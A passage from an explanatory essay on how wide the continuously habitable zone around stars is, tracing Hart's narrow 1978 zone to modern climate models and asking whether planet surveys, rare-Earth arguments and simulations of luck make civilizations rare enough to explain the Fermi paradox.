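| The same, maximum greenhouse limit | 0.95 to 1.67 | 0.95 to 1.40 |
| Kopparapu and colleagues, 2013 | 0.99 to 1.70 | 0.99 to 1.42 |
| Haqq-Misra and colleagues, 2026 | 0.97 to 1.61 | 0.97 to 1.35 |

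On the 2026 figures, the continuous zone is about 0.38 AU wide, or six times as wide as Hart's 1978 zone. All of the widening is at the outer edge.

Mars gives some evidence that the outer edge could be farther out. It apparently had flowing water 3.8 billion years ago, when it received only 32% of the sunlight Earth receives now. A planet would get that little today at 1.77 AU, which is beyond every limit in the table. Kopparapu and colleagues inferred that Mars probably had another greenhouse gas besides carbon dioxide, and cited a calculation in which 3 bars of carbon dioxide mixed with 10% hydrogen would have kept it warm enough for liquid water. But Mars also shows that distance alone doesn't make a planet habitable. It has about a ninth of Earth's mass, so its interior cooled quickly, and Kasting and Catling argued that once widespread volcanism ended, nothing returned carbon dioxide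 to its air.

### Why smaller stars regained a zone

Hart had ruled out most K stars and all M stars because they brighten too slowly to make up for the greenhouse gases that his planets lose. With the thermostat, slow brightening becomes an advantage. If carbon dioxide adjusts to the temperature, the danger of freezing is greatest when the star is young and faint, and the danger of overheating is greatest at the end. The width of the zone then follows

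r_outer / r_inner ∝ [L(start) / L(end)]^(1/2)

This inverts the brightness ratio in Hart's rule, putting the earlier brightness in the numerator. With the 2026 limits, the outer edge would be 1.66 times as far out as the inner edge around a star that never brightened. For the Sun, which has brightened, it is 1.39 times as far out.

Kasting, Whitmire and Reynolds found that K and M stars have wider continuous zones than the Sun, and F stars narrower ones. They measured width as the ratio of the zone's outer distance to its inner distance, which they thought was fairer because the Solar System's planets are spaced by roughly constant ratios. In AU, small stars have narrower zones than the Sun, and those zones are closer in. A star that emits a tenth of the Sun's light has its zone about a third as far out.

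They recommended the warmer K stars alongside G stars as the best places to look for extraterrestrial life, but had doubts about M stars. A planet close enough to an M star to be warm may become tidally locked, with one side always facing the star. More recent work makes tidal locking look less serious. According to *Climates of Terrestrial Exoplanets and Biosignatures* (2026), slowly rotating planets can stay habitable closer to their star than fast rotators can.

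A harder problem is that M stars are much brighter before they settle onto the main sequence than they are later, so the assumption that the early danger is cold does not hold for their planets. In *Extreme Water Loss and Abiotic O2 Buildup on Planets Throughout the Habitable Zones of M Dwarfs*, Luger and Barnes (2015) calculated that planets in what later becomes the habitable zone could spend several hundred million years in a runaway greenhouse and lose several oceans' worth of water.

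M stars also produce flares and ultraviolet light that can strip away an atmosphere. Astronomers have begun to test this with the James Webb Space Telescope on the seven planets of the M star TRAPPIST-1. In *No thick carbon dioxide atmosphere on the rocky exoplanet TRAPPIST-1 c*, Zieba and colleagues (2023) ruled out such an atmosphere, but that planet orbits too close to its star to be in the habitable zone. For TRAPPIST-1 e, which is within the zone, Espinoza and colleagues (2025) found in *JWST-TST DREAMS* that a hydrogen-dominated atmosphere was unlikely, but could not tell whether the planet had a heavier one or none. The case for K stars is therefore much stronger than for M stars.

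### What could narrow the zone again

The thermostat depends on volcanic gas, and a planet far from its star may need a lot of it. For a planet at the 2026 outer edge, with 8.7 bars of carbon dioxide and a surface at 273 K, Walker and colleagues' formula gives weathering at about nine times today's rate. To maintain that much carbon dioxide, the planet would need volcanoes that release about nine times as much gas as the Earth's, or far less land. This is a rough extrapolation, but it shows that a planet could be inside the calculated zone and still unable to stay warm.

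Such a planet might alternate between freezing and thawing. *Not Earth-like Yet Temperate?* (2026) describes how weathering removes carbon dioxide until the planet freezes, then volcanic gas builds up until the ice melts and weathering resumes. *Limit cycles can reduce the width of the habitable zone* (2016) found that around Sun-like stars this happens only where volcanoes release less carbon dioxide than the Earth's do now, and that it should not happen on planets of K and M stars. Microbes might survive repeated global freezes, but intelligent life on land probably would not.

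Carbon dioxide could also freeze onto the surface and become permanently trapped. *The Influence of Surface CO2 Condensation* (2021) found that this happens over a much smaller range of distances if the planet starts out warm.

Weathering may differ from planet to planet. It uses up the minerals in exposed rock, so *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets* (2025) examines whether mountain building can supply fresh rock fast enough. Lehmer, Catling and Krissansen-Totton (2020), in *Carbonate-Silicate Cycle Predictions of Earth-like Planetary Climates and Testing the Habitable Zone*, simulated 1,200 planets with different land areas, volcanic activity and weathering chemistry. Of these, 1,050 had stable, habitable climates, and the rest froze completely or grew too hot to keep their oceans. This gives some support to a wide zone, but most of the ranges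 used for these properties came from studies of the Earth, and the model counted planets as habitable at average temperatures as low as −25 °C.

A planet that starts too hot may never form oceans. Turbet and colleagues (2021), in *Day–night cloud asymmetry prevents early oceans on Venus but not on Earth*, simulated young planets whose water was all steam. Clouds gathered on the night side, where they trapped heat without reflecting sunlight, so the steam could condense only if the planet received less than about 95% of the Earth's present sunlight. Around the young Sun, that limit was at about 0.86 AU, so it doesn't narrow the Sun's continuous zone. Around a star that hardly brightens, the limit could be farther out than the usual inner edge, which would reduce the advantage of small stars.

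Astronomers have not yet confirmed the thermostat on any planet outside the Solar System. If it is common, planets farther from their stars should tend to have more carbon dioxide. Lehmer and colleagues calculated that planets would vary so much that telescopes would have to measure at least 83 Earth-like planets to detect this trend with about 95% confidence. Bixel and Apai (2021) simulated such surveys in *Bioverse* and concluded that the surveys would have to search a large volume of space because habitable planets may be uncommon.

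The inner edge may be easier to test, since a steam atmosphere makes a planet look larger, but Hart and the later models already agree about that edge. Schlecker and colleagues used the same software in *The Habitable Zone Inner Edge Discontinuity as an Imprint of Runaway Greenhouse Climates on Exoplanet Demographics* (2024). They estimated that precise measurements of about 100 planets could reveal the change in size, provided that at least a tenth of those inside the edge have runaway greenhouse climates.

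## Would a narrow zone make civilizations rare enough?

A narrow zone would not make civilizations rare enough by itself. Even within Hart's limits, the Galaxy would probably hold around ten million suitable planets or more, and nearly all of them would have to fail to produce a civilization for some other reason. Hart relied mainly on the argument that life almost never begins. Widening the zone to its modern limits and including the small stars he excluded multiplies the number of planets by about 70 at most, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how likely life is to begin. Civilizations could also be rare even if the zone is wide, because the Earth may have stayed habitable partly by luck.

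### Hart's own count

In the last chapter of *Extraterrestrials*, edited by Zuckerman and Hart (1995), Hart estimated the number of civilizations in the Galaxy. He used a version of the Drake equation, which multiplies the number of stars by the fraction that pass each step on the way to a civilization.

| Step | Hart's estimate | Number remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the Galaxy | 200 billion | 200 billion |
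| Enough heavy elements to form planets like the Earth | 50% | 100 billion |
| Mass between 0.83 and 1.2 Suns | 10% | 10 billion |
| Has planets | 10% | 1 billion |
| Has a habitable planet | 1% | 10 million |
| Intelligence evolves, if life begins | 10% | 1 million |
| Intelligent species develops and sustains advanced technology | 50% | 500,000 |

The table leaves out the fraction of habitable planets where life begins. If life began on all of them, there would be 500,000 civilizations.

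The zone affects two of these steps. It limits which stars qualify, and it is one reason Hart expected only 1% of planetary systems to include a habitable planet. The 1% also accounts for the planet's size, because in Hart's simulations only planets of 0.85 to 1.33 Earth masses kept moderate conditions for more than 2 billion years. Together the two steps cut the count by a factor of 1,000. Hart considered all these estimates highly uncertain. He noted that very cautious guesses could bring the final figure down to 10, while some optimists had put it as high as a billion.

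Half a million civilizations would be hard to reconcile with Fact A, the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth, so Hart turned to the origin of life. He imagined a strand of DNA, 600 nucleotides long, that could start evolution by itself. There is enough nitrogen near the Earth's surface for about 10⁴¹ such strands. If each one broke up and recombined 30 times a second, 10 billion years would produce at most 10⁶⁰ different strands. Hart assumed that any of the four nucleotides would do at 400 of the positions, that either of two would do at another 100, and that the last 100 had to be exactly right. The chance that a random strand works is then

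(1/2)¹⁰⁰ × (1/4)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁹⁰

and the chance that life begins on a given planet is 10⁶⁰ × 10⁻⁹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. Hart thought the true figure was much lower, since DNA can't copy itself without other complex molecules.

With odds this low, the narrow zone hardly matters. The expected number of civilizations per galaxy is about 5 × 10⁻²⁵, and removing the zone's thousandfold reduction would raise it only to 5 × 10⁻²².

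The 10⁻³⁰ figure, however, depends heavily on a guess about the simplest molecule that could start evolution. If the 100 positions with two acceptable nucleotides could take any of the four, the chance per strand would be about 10⁻⁶⁰, and 10⁶⁰ attempts would make life likely on every suitable planet. This doesn't show that life is common, because Hart's number of attempts is deliberately generous. Hart also assumed that the molecule had to form by chance, with no simpler self-copying chemistry before it. He admitted that he could not rule out some unknown process that arranges nucleotides usefully, but saw no reason to assume one.

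Hart also considered why we exist if the odds are so poor. He compared our position to watching a film of a coin landing heads 40 times in a row. The film would strongly suggest that the coin is unbalanced, unless the filmmaker had recorded a trillion runs and shown only the successful one. Hart believed that the universe is infinite, in which case life begins somewhere however small the chance, and observers exist only in the places where it does.

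### Counting planets in the zone

Some readers gave the zone more weight than Hart did. The science writer Isaac Asimov concluded in 1980 that if Hart's simulation was accurate, the probability of a planet lying in the zone would be "close to 0.0". Levenson, who quotes the passage, replied that Asimov had not done the calculation.

Levenson's calculation assumes that planets' orbits are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with each orbit on average 1.73 times as large as the one inside it, as in the Solar System. A zone narrower than that ratio catches a planet with probability

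ln(r_outer / r_inner) / ln 1.73

For Hart's 1979 limits, this ratio is 0.047/0.548, or 8.6%. Levenson then scaled down Dole's 1964 estimate that the Galaxy has 600 million habitable planets. The first two rows below are Levenson's, and the others apply the same method to later zones.

| Zone | Limits (AU) | Chance of a planet | Habitable planets in the Galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dole, 1964 | 0.86 to 1.24 | 67% | 600 million |
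| Hart, 1979 | 0.958 to 1.004 | 8.6% | 77 million |
| Kasting, Whitmire and Reynolds, 1993 | 0.95 to 1.15 | 35% | 313 million |
| Illustration from 2026 limits | 0.966 to 1.35 | 61% | 549 million |

The calculation assumes that other systems have similar spacing, that their orbits fall at random relative to the zone, and that the rest of Dole's estimate holds. The exact spacing matters little. From Mercury to Neptune, it averages about 1.73 if the asteroid belt counts as a planet and 1.86 if it doesn't. The larger figure lowers the chance of a planet in Hart's zone to 7.5%.

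Hart's zone also excludes about 90% of stars, including nearly all K and M stars. If none of that loss is already in Dole's figure, the 77 million planets fall to about 8 million, close to Hart's own count of 10 million.

If only one of those 8 million planets is to have produced a civilization, the remaining steps together would have to succeed about once in 8 million tries. With Hart's estimates for intelligence and technology, life would have to begin on about one planet in 400,000. That is rare, but far more common than one in 10³⁰. Assuming that civilizations are short-lived doesn't help much, because every one of them would have to die out before it spread.

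Stephen Webb's *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens … Where Is Everybody?* (2015) lists narrow continuously habitable zones as number 57 of 75 proposed solutions to the Fermi paradox. Webb noted that the other factors in the Drake equation would determine whether a narrow zone could reduce the number of civilizations to one. He concluded from later climate models and planet surveys that the Galaxy probably has plenty of places where life could exist.

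### What the planet surveys found

Astronomers can now estimate the number of planets from observations, mainly by NASA's Kepler space telescope. Kepler detected planets by the slight dimming they cause when passing in front of their stars. The estimates for Sun-like stars still involve extrapolation, because Kepler's statistics are complete only for planets that orbit in less than about 100 days.

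In 2013, Erik Petigura and colleagues estimated the frequency of Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars at 22%. According to *Search for habitable planets should be more conservative* (2013), Kopparapu and Kasting thought this could be twice the true figure because it assumed too wide a zone. A NASA working group later estimated about 24%, which Bixel and Apai reduced to 7.5%. Many small planets close to their stars may be the cores of larger planets that have lost their gas. Similar planets farther out would keep their gas and not resemble the Earth, so the number of small planets near a star is a poor guide to the number in its habitable zone.

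Bryson and colleagues (2021) used Kepler data to estimate a higher average of 0.37 to 0.60 rocky planets per star in a conservative habitable zone, counting a wider range of planet sizes. Bixel and Apai pointed out that the uncertainties were so large that 7.5% was within the margin of error of some of these estimates.

Even the low figure leaves many planets. If 10% of the Galaxy's 200 billion stars are roughly Sun-like, frequencies of 7.5% and 24% give 1.5 billion and 4.8 billion planets. Both frequencies are for a zone of 0.95 to 1.67 AU. Hart's 1979 zone is only about a twelfth as wide on a logarithmic scale, which leaves 125 to 400 million planets. His limits on planet size might cut this by another factor of five, and his allowance for stars poor in heavy elements by a factor of two, leaving about 12 to 40 million. This is somewhat more than Hart estimated, largely because he assumed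 that only a tenth of stars have planets.

### One requirement among many

Several moderately rare conditions could together supply the missing factor of millions. Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee argued in *Rare Earth* (2000) that complex life needs an improbable combination of conditions, though microbes may be common. They thought the habitable zone for animals was probably narrower than the zone for life in general, but did not use climate models to calculate its width.

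The zone is only one item on their list. LibreTexts' *Rare Earth* gives others, including plate tectonics to stabilize the climate, a magnetic field to protect the atmosphere, a giant outer planet to intercept comets, and a safe location in the Galaxy. Another is a large moon. In the preface to *Extraterrestrials*, Zuckerman cited calculations that Earth's tilt would vary widely and rapidly without the Moon, causing devastating changes in the seasons. He suggested that a shortage of large moons could itself explain the absence of aliens.

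The geophysicist David Waltham, in *Is Earth Special?*, showed how quickly such conditions reduce the number of suitable planets. If the Earth has a dozen independent properties that each occur on 10% of planets, only one planet in a trillion has all of them. He estimates that the Galaxy has 200 billion planets, so the Earth would almost certainly be the only one there with all twelve. Hart's zone would count as one such property, since it has an 8.6% chance of containing a planet. Hart's limits leave 8 million planets, and about seven more 10% properties would reduce that number to one.

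This works only if the properties are necessary for complex life and independent of one another. Plate tectonics and a magnetic field, for example, both depend on how a planet's interior cools, so a planet with one may be more likely to have the other. It is also easy to mistake the Earth's peculiarities for requirements in hindsight. Waltham compared planets to pebbles on a beach, each unique in some way. In his review, he found no convincing evidence that any single property of the Earth or the Solar System had to be unusual for observers to arise.

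*The Cosmic Zoo* describes two objections to using the zone in this argument. Life elsewhere might not need liquid water, and planets unlike Earth might keep water on their surfaces over a much wider range of orbits. The second objection is stronger because the first depends on a chemistry that nobody has observed.

Kasting devoted a chapter of *How to Find a Habitable Planet* to whether the Earth is rare. According to the Times Higher Education review, he opposed the view that the Earth's chance circumstances make it special, perhaps even unique. The wide zone in his climate models addresses only the part of that view that concerns a planet's orbit. It doesn't address the other items on Ward and Brownlee's list, or show whether other planets have the Earth's weathering thermostat.

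### Was the Earth lucky?

Earth's history is a poor guide to how often planets stay habitable. Intelligent observers can evolve only on a planet that stays habitable long enough, so they will find that their planet has a long habitable past even if most planets do not stay habitable that long. Waltham calls this anthropic selection. It is the same reasoning as Hart's film of the coin, applied to climate instead of the origin of life.

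It offers another reason to doubt that small stars are good places for intelligent life. If intelligence requires n very unlikely evolutionary steps, the chance that all of them have happened grows roughly as the nth power of the time available. The smallest stars live almost 100 times as long as the Sun, so with three steps their planets would eventually be roughly a million times as likely to produce observers. Since we orbit a fairly large star, Waltham inferred that something makes planets of small stars less suitable.

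Waltham (2017), in *Star Masses and Star-Planet Distances for Earth-like Habitability*, estimated that stars hosting intelligent life probably have 0.78 to 1.04 times the Sun's mass, if tidal locking is what makes smaller stars unsuitable. The lower end of this range is close to Hart's lower limit of 0.83, although the reasoning is entirely different. But the estimate assumes that the Earth is not a highly unusual inhabited planet. Also, the universe is less than 14 billion years old, so the planets of small stars have not yet had most of the extra time that would make observers there much more likely.

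An earlier study gave more direct evidence of luck. It compared the Earth's Milankovitch cycles, which are slow changes in a planet's orbit and tilt that alter its climate, with those of similar simulated systems. *Earth Is Not Random*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reproduced the abstract. The Earth's cycles were unusually slow on three measures, with a probability below 10⁻⁵ that all three results arose by chance. The study's interpretation was that observers need a stable climate.

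Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, used simulations to test how much luck might matter. He generated 100,000 planets and tracked only the surface temperature T of each one:

dT/dt = f(T) + φt

Here f(T) is the combined effect of all the planet's feedbacks at a given temperature, and φt is a slow drift caused by factors such as a brightening star. The program used between 2 and 20 evenly spaced temperatures from −10 to 60 °C, gave each a random rate of warming or cooling, and interpolated between them. Some planets therefore had feedbacks that stabilized their temperature over part of the range, while others tended toward runaway heating or cooling.

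Each planet then had to survive 3 billion years of random shocks representing events such as huge volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts. An average run included about 12,000 shocks of around 2 degrees, 220 of around 8 degrees and two or three of around 32 degrees. A planet failed as soon as its temperature left the range of −10 to 60 °C. Tyrrell simulated every planet 100 times, changing the starting temperature and the shocks but keeping its feedbacks and long-term drift the same.

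Of the 100,000 planets, 8,710 stayed habitable in at least one of their 100 runs, but only one stayed habitable in all of them. Overall, 1.45% of runs succeeded. A planet that succeeded on its first run had a 39% chance of succeeding on a second. That is 27 times the overall rate, so a planet's own properties matter a great deal, but most planets that succeeded on the first run would still have failed on the second. Tyrrell concluded that the Earth's long habitability was probably not inevitable.

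If the real success rate were 1.45%, about 8 million of the 549 million planets in the widest zone in the table above would remain, the same number that Hart's zone leaves after excluding small stars. But the percentage comes from a model, and the success rate differed greatly across the 37 variations that Tyrrell tried. Chance and feedbacks both mattered in every variation. Waltham, who is generally sympathetic to the role of luck, told the magazine Eos that this was somewhat inevitable because the model had included both from the start.

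### The case for a strong thermostat

Tyrrell's simulation also supports the view that the Earth needed a thermostat. Even with relatively mild shocks and no long-term drift, a planet with no feedbacks failed in all 1,000 runs, while one with an ideal thermostat survived all 1,000.

The Earth's carbon cycle gives an independent reason to expect a thermostat. If carbon entered and left the air and oceans at rates that differed by 25%, the oceans could freeze within a few million years or boil within a few tens of millions. Liquid water has lasted for 3 or 4 billion years, so the two rates are very unlikely to have stayed close enough by chance alone. The Earth also seems to have recovered from several near-global freezes, known as Snowball Earth episodes. Tyrrell considers them possible near misses, but a weathering thermostat would also lead to recovery. Intense weathering in a warm, carbon-rich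 atmosphere would produce layers of carbonate rock like those left after the freezes.

It is less clear whether weathering did most of the stabilizing. If it worked as a simple thermostat, it should have slowed as the Earth cooled over the past 66 million years, but Tyrrell notes that it does not seem to have done so. *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets* leaves open whether scientists have overestimated the importance of weathering because they are studying a planet that stayed habitable. Biological effects on weathering may also have helped prevent global freezes during the past 541 million years, in which case a lifeless planet might be less stable.

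Arthur and Nicholson (2023) used simple dice models in *Does Gaia Play Dice?* to show how survival can make systems seem to improve when they don't. In one model, based on "selection by survival", the average score rises only because the sample changes, not because the surviving systems tend to improve. A group of old planets could look well regulated for the same reason.

Even strong evidence for a thermostat on the Earth would therefore not show that other planets usually have one. Different assumptions about feedbacks explain much of the gap between Tyrrell's result and the simulations by Lehmer and colleagues, in which most planets had habitable climates. Lehmer's team gave every planet a version of the Earth's weathering cycle, while Tyrrell assigned feedbacks at random, with no general tendency toward stability. Tyrrell's assumption may be too pessimistic, because all planets radiate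 more heat as they warm. But planets with oceans also share the destabilizing effects of ice and water vapor.

*Not Earth-like Yet Temperate?* adds a generic extra feedback to an Earth-like climate. Extra stabilizing feedbacks made little difference over 5 billion years, apparently because the Earth's existing ones were already enough. Strong destabilizing feedbacks more often made the planet uninhabitable. So a planet could stay mild without exactly the Earth's feedbacks, provided that it had a similar thermostat and nothing strong enough to overwhelm it. No one knows how many planets meet that condition. *Habitability of Exoplanet Waterworlds* (2018) points out that scientists don't understand the Earth's stabilizing feedbacks well enough to say whether they are common among planets or very rare.
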